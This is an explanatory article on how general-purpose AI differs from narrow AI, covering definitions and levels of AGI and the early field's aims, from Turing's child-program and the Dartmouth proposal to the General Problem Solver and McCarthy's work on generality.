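# General-purpose AI and narrow AI: the founders' goal of machines that can do most human cognitive tasks

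## What "general" and "narrow" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people use their minds for. A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or catching spelling mistakes. A general-purpose AI system does many different kinds of cognitive task, including some its builders never had in mind. The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s wanted one machine that could take on the range of problems a human mind can. For decades their successors mostly built narrow systems, and general-purpose ones reached the public only in the 2020s, as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It has no agreed threshold, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is close may be using different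 definitions.

Most of today's general-purpose systems are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it) that learns to predict the next piece of text and then goes through further training to make it useful. The adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they store what the network has learned. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

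### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the military consequences of molecular manufacturing and advanced AI. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people wherever an operation needs human intelligence. The people who later spread the term did not know his paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that this title was too controversial to keep, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the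 suggestion to about 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing name, "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly disparaged programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the common factor that psychologists find behind people's scores on different mental tests. The field's mood was another reason to want a shared name. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, George Musser quotes Goertzel as saying that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was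 considered "a nutcase" in the 1990s, during a slump that researchers call an AI winter.

### Breadth and level

The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted, and many people now use it for superintelligence, a machine far better than the best people at nearly everything. To avoid this confusion, Musser separates breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, from level, which is how well it does them, usually compared with people. For example, a pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

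Confusing narrow AI with general AI has misled even experts. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very near. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, cited the remark as a caution in *What is AGI?* (2013), because computers had by then outplayed the best human players for about 15 years and AGI still looked decades away.

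In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) combined the two measurements into a grid, with six levels of performance as rows and narrow and general as columns. A system counts as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
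| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | none | Pocket calculator | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that followed typed orders about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa | None yet |
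| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess engine Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues placed the calculator at Level 0 because they did not count it as AI. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. They did not list the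 tasks that make a system general or set the share of them it must pass. They expected that share to be very high but probably short of 100%.

Judging by breadth alone leads to a different conclusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code, but not reliably correct code, has breadth but doesn't perform well enough.

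The grid has a graded scale for level and only a yes or no for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know the degree. Their own scale has five steps above zero:

- G.1: the system masters one task and cannot carry the ability over even to a close neighbour.
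- G.2: it masters a family of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

They rate AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2, and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. The objection seems fair. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, yet their grid puts AlphaGo and a fully self-driving car in the same column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) offers a simpler fix by adding a third column, "Broad", between the other two. The five degrees also have a weakness. They rely on words like "mastery" and "successfully"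 without specifying the level of performance required, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still rate its breadth differently.

Stockfish is Superhuman and narrow on the grid, and G.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. A translation app is harder to place. Morris and colleagues mention one as the kind of tool that a Competent narrow system makes practical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate one, but a program that handles dozens of language pairs fits their description of G.2. A current assistant such as OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, is general on the grid and at least G.3, arguably G.4. Its performance level on the grid is disputed. OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived with Astra, while Goertzel told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

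### What counts as a cognitive task

"Most human cognitive tasks" leaves out physical work. Morris and colleagues hold that a robot body would broaden what a system can do but is not required for AGI, although they allow that some knowledge of the world may turn out to require one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than its sensors or actuators. A machine could therefore meet either definition without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

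Some researchers have proposed that AGI should also be able to do physical tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of AGI in 2022, one of which was to cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and Goertzel and others suggested that a robot should walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Marcus has since co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which includes no such physical test. Burnell and colleagues do include a physical element, listing motor movements alongside speech and text among the outputs that a general system should be able to produce.

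Cognitive tasks include the mental part of dealing with other people, such as a nurse's conversation with a frightened patient, but not physical work such as lifting the patient. Definitions differ considerably in how much weight they give to social ability. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include theory of mind (working out what other people think and want) as a single item under reasoning.

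"General" also covers the ability to learn a new job, which matters because, as Morris and colleagues point out, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. MIRI made the same point with a thought experiment about a "Kludge AI", a bundle of many of the best narrow programs that is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The bundle would be broader than any of its parts and, like most people, mediocre or worse at most things, but MIRI did not count it as general because it could not necessarily handle an arbitrary new problem or carry what it learned in one domain into another. Learning is also where language models have been weakest. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

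### Tasks, paid work or abilities

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count. The same system can meet one definition and fail another, even when everyone agrees on what it can do. Each definition also rests on unstated assumptions about which people, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort apply.

Legg and Goertzel popularised the definition of an AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

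OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much higher bar than Legg's definition, which Morris and colleagues match to their Competent level, the 50th percentile of skilled adults. They match the charter's definition to Exceptional, the 99th percentile. They like that the charter uses a measure, economic value, that does not depend on how the machine works. But they object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear price, and that law or custom may keep a machine out of a job it could do. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, had already addressed the second problem in his "employment test". He first required programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily do, then required only that they be able to. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission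 of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They test for ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The definition is meant to describe human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". A system could get a full score and still lack the specialist knowledge to do a tax lawyer's work. Software might also take over a large part of paid office work but fall short of a full score because it can't remember what happened the week before.

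### Whether "human-level" means anything

All of these definitions measure machines against people, whose abilities vary. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" therefore fails as a definition. Ability differs with schooling, culture, stage of life and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine a person's abilities into one level. People are also specialists who do well on tasks their surroundings prepared them for, such as conversation, but fail at large sums that any computer can do easily. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to popularize the word "general", concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

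Majumdar's substitute is to measure generality against a stated mix of tasks:

generality of A = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, μ is the mix of tasks, B is the budget of computing, memory and time, and Π is the score on a single task. Suppose a hypothetical system scores 0.9 on writing tasks and 0.1 on learning an unfamiliar job. Its generality, which is its average score over the mix, is 0.74 if writing makes up 80% of the tasks and learning the rest. If writing makes up only 20%, the same system's generality is 0.26. Majumdar also has a stricter version, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. With a fraction of 10%, the system gets 0.1 on either mix, because the learning tasks make up more than 10% of both.

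The argument counts against claims that a machine is "general" or "human-level" only when they leave the settings unspecified. Majumdar accepts this limit and calls such claims undefined rather than false. Burnell and colleagues propose one way to specify the settings. They would give the system and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools, then report the system's rank among those people separately for each of the ten faculties they identify.

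The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults skilled at each task, such as translators for translation and programmers for code. No single person reaches the median of every such group, and MIRI doubted that anyone could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. A "Competent" AGI on the DeepMind grid would therefore be more broadly skilled than any person, whereas a system at the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample might have the abilities of an ordinary adult without the skills of any profession.

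## What the founders set out to build, 1950 to 1971

The idea of one machine for many jobs is older than the field of AI. In "On Computable Numbers" (1936–7), the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine could produce any computable sequence, which is roughly a string of digits that some machine could produce by following fixed rules. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, describes this result as the foundation of all modern computing devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* connects his later argument about thinking machines to the concept of computability in the 1936–7 paper.

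### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules. When the clerk starts a new job, he gets a new book. In the machine, a store replaces both the clerk's paper and his book. An executive unit performs single operations, such as adding the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302. A control makes sure the machine carries out its instructions in the right order. Some instructions make the control jump to a different place in the list if a certain position contains 0, which lets the machine repeat a process until some condition holds.

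Turing then considered machines that move in jumps between separate states. His example was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second, lights a lamp in one of its three positions, and stops when someone pulls a lever. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each present position and lever setting, so anyone with the table can predict what the wheel will do. A digital computer can make the same predictions, and if it is fast enough, it can stand in for the wheel. It can do the same for any other machine that has such a table, provided it has enough storage. One computer can therefore replace any number of special-purpose machines, with a different program for each.

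Universality of computation falls well short of general intelligence. Turing noted that somebody has to write a new program for each machine the computer is to imitate. A laptop can run both a chess program and a spelling checker, but neither program can help with the other's task, and the laptop can do nothing for which it has no program. A general-purpose AI has to cope with tasks for which nobody wrote a program.

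Claude Shannon, the mathematician who developed information theory, described two further limits in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser (2016) collected. The first is speed. A computer that imitates another machine has to work through a description of it, so it usually runs much slower. The second limit, which Shannon thought more important, is that a computer can imitate a machine only if someone can describe that machine in full detail, and nobody could do this for the brain. If the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it, but someone would still have to work out what program to write.

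### The child-program

Turing also thought the problem was mainly one of programming, and he estimated how much programming it would take. His test of success was the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The game tested breadth because the questioner could bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to play well, which was half his figure for the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. But he wrote only about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, a billion digits would take a million working days, or roughly fifty years for a team of sixty if they discarded none of their work.

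Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was simple, perhaps like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would have to supply only the mechanism. He assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

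Turing did not expect the first child-program to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment acting as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who has found the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

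Turing considered teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. These signals alone would be far too slow, because the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it. The teacher therefore also needed a language in which to give the machine facts and orders. Turing had built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

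Turing's child-program is a design for generality, because the machine would learn new tasks. He accepted that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Shadbolt similarly describes today's deep neural networks as black boxes whose weights somehow encode their decisions.

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He left out physical abilities on purpose, as most later definitions of AGI do. He cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teacher and pupil need only some way of communicating in both directions. Some people favoured starting with a very abstract activity such as chess, while others preferred to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was better and recommended trying both.

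### The Dartmouth proposal

The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. The mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Shannon had applied for funding on 31 August 1955. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described a two-month study by ten men. They would work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

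The conjecture builds on Turing's universality. A computer can carry out any process that someone has described exactly, so the open question is whether every part of intelligence can be described that way. Shannon's remarks of 1961 do not contradict the conjecture he had signed, which was only about what is possible in principle, but they do show how little it implied about what could be done in practice.

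The proposal listed seven topics:

1. Automatic computers: how to write programs that make full use of existing machines.
2. Language: how to program a computer to manipulate words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, as much of human thought may do.
3. Neuron nets: how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation: how to measure efficiency, so as to rule out methods that simply try every possible answer.
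5. Self-improvement: how a machine might make itself better.
6. Abstractions: how a machine might form general ideas from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

Most of these topics are abilities that many tasks require, and none is a single task such as chess. In that respect, the list resembles the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI 70 years later.

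The four men made a modest promise for the summer. They named four problems: getting machines to use language, to form abstractions and concepts, to solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and to improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on "one or more" of them. A collection of separate programs, each simulating one feature of intelligence, would be enough to confirm their conjecture, and they didn't ask for a single machine that could do everything. They came closest to describing a whole mind when they remarked that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself.

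They also wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Turing had taken much the same view, partly because the components of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Minsky went further in a 1961 panel discussion, where he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory.

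The founders were right that nobody knew what to program, but they seem to have badly underestimated the hardware needed, at least for the kind of general system people eventually built. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is more than a hundred times the number of binary digits Turing thought sufficient for the imitation game, and each parameter takes several binary digits to store.

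### Simon and Newell's "coextensive" range

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and the RAND Corporation in California. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, they preferred to call the new field "complex information processing". On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations well. Simon and Newell published the speech as a joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

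In the speech, Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known technique. Most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. Drafting a sick-leave policy means finding words, and nobody has an exact measure of how good a school system is. People deal with such problems by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee an answer. Simon announced that he and his colleagues had begun to program computers to do the same. He said that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The blog Conversable Economist reprinted long extracts from the speech in 2020.

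Simon could point to several programs. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with their colleague Cliff Shaw, discovered proofs of theorems in logic. Other computers designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music in the style of Palestrina. Each program did one kind of thing, and Simon warned his listeners that there were still very few successful examples. His forecast that computers would handle a wide range of problems therefore rested on a theory: if people solve every sort of problem with the same kinds of heuristics, a computer that has those heuristics should be able to solve the same range of problems.

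The sentence could describe one program that covers the whole range or a large set of specialised ones, and Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant. A set of specialised programs would be close to the "Kludge AI" that MIRI refused to count as general. Newell and Simon's next big program, the General Problem Solver, suggests that they did want one method for many problems. In 1960 Simon also wrote that machines would be technically capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that this claim is less sweeping in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

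In their *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell replied to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who by their account thought their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

### Why they worked on chess and theorems

Much of the founders' own programming went into chess, checkers and mathematical proof, but many of them saw this as more than work on narrow AI. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, and the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that the first AI researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers expected to find these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other fields.

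Chess attracted researchers partly because brute force looked hopeless. In his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 move choices for checkers and about 10^120 for chess. No computer could ever finish the chess search, so a good program would have to select which moves to examine, as people do.

Some techniques for searching selectively are general. Minsky gave the example of a problem with ten options at each of 20 steps, which has 10^20 possible sequences. If a planner can find four evenly spaced intermediate goals, the problem splits into five searches of four steps each. Each search has 10^4 sequences, so the total falls to 50,000. This works for any problem that can be split this way, whether in chess, geometry or logic.

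An argument about the Logic Theorist shows what these researchers wanted. The logician Hao Wang showed that other mechanical methods could prove the same theorems with far less computation and would always find a proof if one existed, whereas the Logic Theorist could fail to. Minsky accepted that Wang's methods performed better, but he thought some of the criticism missed the point, because Newell, Shaw and Simon cared less about these theorems than about "the general problem of solving difficult problems". Wang's program could not use earlier results. It also never had to decide when to abandon an approach, a difficulty Minsky expected to return with harder mathematics.

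The belief in chess did not hold up. Feigenbaum and McCorduck observed that many brilliant chess players are not otherwise exceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 100 to 200 million positions per second with the help of some rules of thumb. Shadbolt notes that transferring that success to other tasks proved much harder. McCarthy later came to a similar view. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes McCarthy as saying that chess programs capture some human playing abilities but depend on the limited branching of the chess move tree. The early researchers had not expected that chess could be played well by methods specific to it.

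Minsky had already doubted that one simple principle would be enough. One candidate was hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to its answer and keeps those that improve it. On hard problems, he wrote, most small changes make no difference and a few make a very large one, so the program wanders without learning anything. He thought an efficient, general problem-solving machine would need many different mechanisms, arranged in hierarchies. He also thought no method of learning from experience could work well in every possible universe.

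Minsky was badly wrong to think that neural networks with little built-in structure would never compete with carefully designed programs. Turing had taken the opposite view when he compared a child's brain to a notebook with many blank sheets, and today's language models are much closer to his idea.

### Licklider's alternative

In his widely read 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a different aim, a close partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work needed before an insight or a decision. They would also help with thinking that couldn't be planned in advance, so that people and machines could manage complex situations together without depending on a fixed program.

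A computer in such a partnership does not need general intelligence, because the person can handle the tasks it can't. But Licklider did not rule out general AI. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980, and he wanted to make good use of the years until then. He said the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

Minsky expressed a similar view at the end of his 1961 survey. Engineers were beginning to build time-sharing systems, which let several people use one large computer at once, and he expected these to make "thinking aids" affordable. He thought that combinations of people and machines might even lead the advance toward AI for a time. He and Licklider differed mainly in emphasis. Minsky saw the partnership as a step toward intelligent machines, while Licklider valued it for what it could do before such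 machines arrived.

### Who stated the general goal

The plainest statement of the goal came late, in McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a typescript in a computer file dated 12 August 1971. He wrote it for his lecture as winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He said that much research had gone into programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and that other researchers had studied particular mechanisms, such as learning or tree search (working through the branching consequences of each choice). He considered this work worthwhile, but he also wanted the field to work on "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human", a problem he called far from solved.

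The phrase "general artificial intelligence" came 26 years before Gubrud's "artificial general intelligence". McCarthy's standard is higher than most later ones because it covers any problem a person can solve, not just most of them. He had to ask for attention to generality in 1971, which suggests that the field was giving it little. He returned to the subject in a 1987 essay with the same title. He credited Turing with two of the ideas behind the goal, the child-program and the advice to base AI on universal computers instead of special-purpose machines.

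Several of the founders wanted general intelligence in machines, but not all of them did. Turing wrote that he hoped for it, and Simon and Newell predicted it. In 1961, Minsky said that machines might surpass people "in general intelligence" within his lifetime and that he believed Simon's group agreed. For Newell, general programs were also a way to study the nature of the human mind, the single question that Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, say he pursued throughout his career.

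The evidence that the other founders sought general AI relies more on hindsight. People now treat the Dartmouth proposal as the founding document of the search for general AI, but its signers committed themselves to less than that. The evidence for what McCarthy wanted before 1971 is partly second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", but Muehlhauser did not find a statement by McCarthy from that time to confirm it. Rochester's biographical note in the proposal mentions only an interest in getting machines to do tasks that previously only people could do, which is compatible with writing a series of narrow programs.

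In 1963 Shannon judged that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all, partly because "problems of any generality" were difficult to program. He suspected that tasks like recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which each function is spread over many components and no single part has an easily described job.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, rejected the whole idea of machines thinking, arguing that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. According to Minsky, Samuel was perhaps the only leading figure in the field to take so strong a position. Minsky replied that a programmer can set up a system that evolves in ways he does not foresee, just as a mathematician can write down axioms without knowing everything that follows from them.

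## Early general programs and the turn to narrow ones

The field had already built the General Problem Solver (GPS) by the time McCarthy asked it to work on generality. Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed GPS in 1957, soon after the Logic Theorist. The Logic Theorist's rules of thumb worked only on symbolic logic, but GPS kept its rules of thumb separate from the subject matter, so the same ones could work on logic, trigonometry or a river-crossing puzzle. Newell, Shaw and Simon also meant GPS as a theory of human thinking, and they modelled its steps on those of college students who thought aloud while solving logic problems.

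### How the General Problem Solver worked

GPS worked on problems that could be described in terms of objects and operators. An object, which most later writers call a state, is a situation such as a chess position or a formula. An operator is anything that turns one state into another, such as a legal chess move or a rule of inference. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to the desired one.

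GPS looked for this sequence by means-ends analysis. It found a difference between the present state and the goal, then chose an operator that reduces that kind of difference. In a 1959 paper in Computers and Automation, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. The car won't start without a new battery, which a repair shop can supply. The parent has to tell the shop that the car needs one, and can do so by telephone. The parent treats each obstacle as a smaller problem and handles it in the same way.

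The program had three main types of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform state A into state B.** GPS compares the two and picks the most important difference. It sets up the goal of reducing that difference, which produces a new state C, and then the goal of transforming C into B.
- **Reduce a difference.** GPS looks in a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that affect it. It picks one and sets up the goal of applying it.
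- **Apply an operator.** GPS checks whether the present state has the form that the operator requires. If it doesn't, GPS sets up the goal of transforming the state into that form.

Because each method sets up goals of the other types, a single problem can produce a long chain of subgoals. To keep the chain moving toward a solution, GPS ranks the differences by difficulty and works on the hard ones first, even if that creates new ones, as long as the new ones are easier. It also checks each goal before pursuing it and rejects those that don't look worthwhile.

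In one of the paper's examples, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first finds that R is at the wrong end. The table links differences of position to a rule that swaps the two halves, so GPS applies that rule. It next finds an "if ... then" where there should be an "or". The first rule listed for this difference doesn't fit the formula, and making it fit would mean removing a difference as hard as the one GPS is already working on. GPS rejects that subgoal and tries another rule, which works. One more swap completes the proof. GPS needed 16 goals to make these three changes, and 33 to prove a short trigonometric identity.

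GPS could also plan. It dropped some of the detail from a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as a plan for solving the original. A plan could fail when GPS tried to carry it out, as the first one did in the paper's example.

### The missionaries and the cannibals

A well-known puzzle shows how subgoals arise. Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two people. All six have to cross, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A state consists of the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank and the position of the boat. The only operator is a crossing with one or two people aboard. There are three kinds of difference: cannibals on the wrong bank, missionaries on the wrong bank, and the boat on the wrong bank. If GPS ranks them in that order, the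 three methods produce these first goals:

1. Transform the starting state into one with everybody on the right bank. The comparison shows three cannibals on the wrong side.
2. Reduce the number of cannibals on the left.
3. Apply a crossing that takes two cannibals to the right. The boat is on the left and the result is legal, so GPS makes the move. Three missionaries and one cannibal remain on the left.
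4. Transform this new state into the final one. There is still a cannibal on the left.
5. Reduce the number of cannibals on the left.
6. Apply another crossing from left to right. This is impossible for now, because the boat is on the right.
7. Reduce the difference in the boat's position.
8. Apply a crossing from right to left. Somebody has to row, so one cannibal comes back.

GPS can now return to goal 6 and send both cannibals across, which leaves the three missionaries alone on the left. It found the step of bringing the boat back by comparing the current state of the puzzle with what the operator required, so nobody had to write an instruction for it.

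The method runs into difficulty halfway through. After five crossings, one missionary and one cannibal are on the left, and the other four people are on the right with the boat. The only legal move that does not undo the previous one takes a missionary and a cannibal back to the left. This move increases the two most important differences, so the ranking gives GPS no reason to choose it, and GPS must find it by trial while looking for a way to return the boat. Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead.

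### What a person had to supply

A person had to turn the puzzle into states, operators and differences before GPS could work on it, and had to do the same for every other subject.

| What the person supplied | Symbolic logic | Trigonometry | Missionaries and cannibals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | Logical formulas | Algebraic expressions containing sines, cosines and so on | Who is on each bank, and where the boat is |
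| Operators | Twelve rules for rewriting or combining formulas | Nine rules of algebra and trigonometry | A crossing with one or two people |
| Differences | Six, such as a missing variable or a wrong connective | Four of the same six | Cannibals, missionaries or the boat on the wrong bank |
| Link from differences to operators | A table | A program that compares expressions, in place of a simple table | Crossings to the right move people, and crossings to the left return the boat |

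The person also ranked the differences by difficulty. This preparation took much of the intelligence needed to solve the problem. Whoever describes the puzzle has already decided to track the number of people on each bank and ignore their names and the width of the river.

Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS "general" because its problem-solving methods were separate from the subject matter. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a much weaker one than the ability to take on an unfamiliar task. They wrote in *Computers and Automation* that GPS would also have to learn rules of thumb for particular subjects, such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines", and that beyond a certain point it would use most of its general methods to discover such rules. The program they described could make only a start on this, but they still had some hope that GPS might be capable of everyday common-sense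 thinking.

George Ernst and Newell tested how far the separation could go in their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They set out to widen the range of problems GPS could handle, without trying to make it solve harder ones. They got it to work on eleven kinds of task, including the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration and sentence parsing. This was a wide range for a program of the 1960s, but solving one kind of task did not help GPS with the next. Most of the difficulty was in the internal representation, the form in which the program stores a problem. The methods compare two states, find the difference and apply an operator, and the representation has to make these operations possible. A richer representation covers more problems but makes each operation harder. Widening the range therefore meant redesigning the representation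 and the methods that depended on it.

In his 1987 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy judged that GPS failed as a general problem solver because problems in general do not take the form of turning one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals is hard to write as rules for reaching them. He credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular subject.

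### McCarthy's database of common sense

McCarthy chose to work on what a program knows before working on how it searches. He had argued since 1958 that a program should hold its beliefs about the world as explicit sentences in logic. He thought a small change in behaviour usually corresponds to a small change in belief but may require a large change to a program's code. Experiments by the IBM researcher Richard Friedberg in 1958 and 1959 supported the point about code. Friedberg tried to make a program learn by changing its instructions at random and testing the result, somewhat as Turing had imagined but without an experimenter to choose the changes. The program learned only to move one bit from one memory cell to another.

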